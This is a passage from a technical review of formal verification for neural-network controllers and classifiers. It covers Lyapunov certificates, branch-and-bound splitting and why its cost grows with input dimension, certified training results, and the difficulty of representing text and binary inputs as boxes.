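- **Contraction**, which means that any two nearby trajectories move closer together.
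- **Bounded disturbances**, which add the disturbance to the verifier's inputs.

Both sides of the Lyapunov condition are zero at the resting state, so the property holds there with no slack, and splitting alone may never finish. To avoid this, one of the tutorial's examples allows a tolerance of one millionth, and Junnarkar and colleagues leave out a tiny region around the resting state.

The tutorial consists mainly of recipes and theorems, so it offers little new evidence about training. It recommends certified training, which it says made a quadrotor controller 5 times faster to verify. Shi and colleagues' own figures give factors of 11 and 80, and the tutorial doesn't explain the difference.

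### Where splitting stops working

All of these systems have few inputs. Halving every side of a box produces 4 pieces with two inputs, 64 with six and 256 with eight. Even one round of splitting would be impossible for a small image, which has hundreds of pixels. CT-BaB slows this growth by splitting only the boxes that fail, one side at a time, but the growth is still steep. For the pendulum with a strong motor, training ended with 68,686 boxes and the verifier examined 12 more. For the quadrotor with a partial view, training ended with 20 million boxes and the verifier examined 2.7 billion.

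The networks are tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller, so the growth in computation comes from the number of inputs and the equations of motion, not from network size. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains controllers and certificates for systems with random noise, using interval bounds over small cells, and describes the exponential growth in the number of cells as a central problem.

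Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the values of hidden neurons during training, instead of only on the inputs. Verifiers for image networks already do this after training, but over small ε-balls, where few neurons are unstable. It's unclear how much splitting on neurons would help over a region that covers everything a system might encounter.

Text raises another problem, because a box describes language poorly. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark in which each sentence is represented as a vector, and the verifier has to prove that the network assigns every vector in a box to the same class. The benchmark has 1,080 instances, each with a 20-second time limit. Its two networks were trained with PGD attacks rather than bounds, so this is verification of adversarially trained networks, not certified training.

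Even a successful proof covers points in the box that no sentence produces. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. The accurate condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each additional "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Developers therefore usually allow everything from 0 to 1, so the network must also behave correctly at meaningless values such as 0.97.
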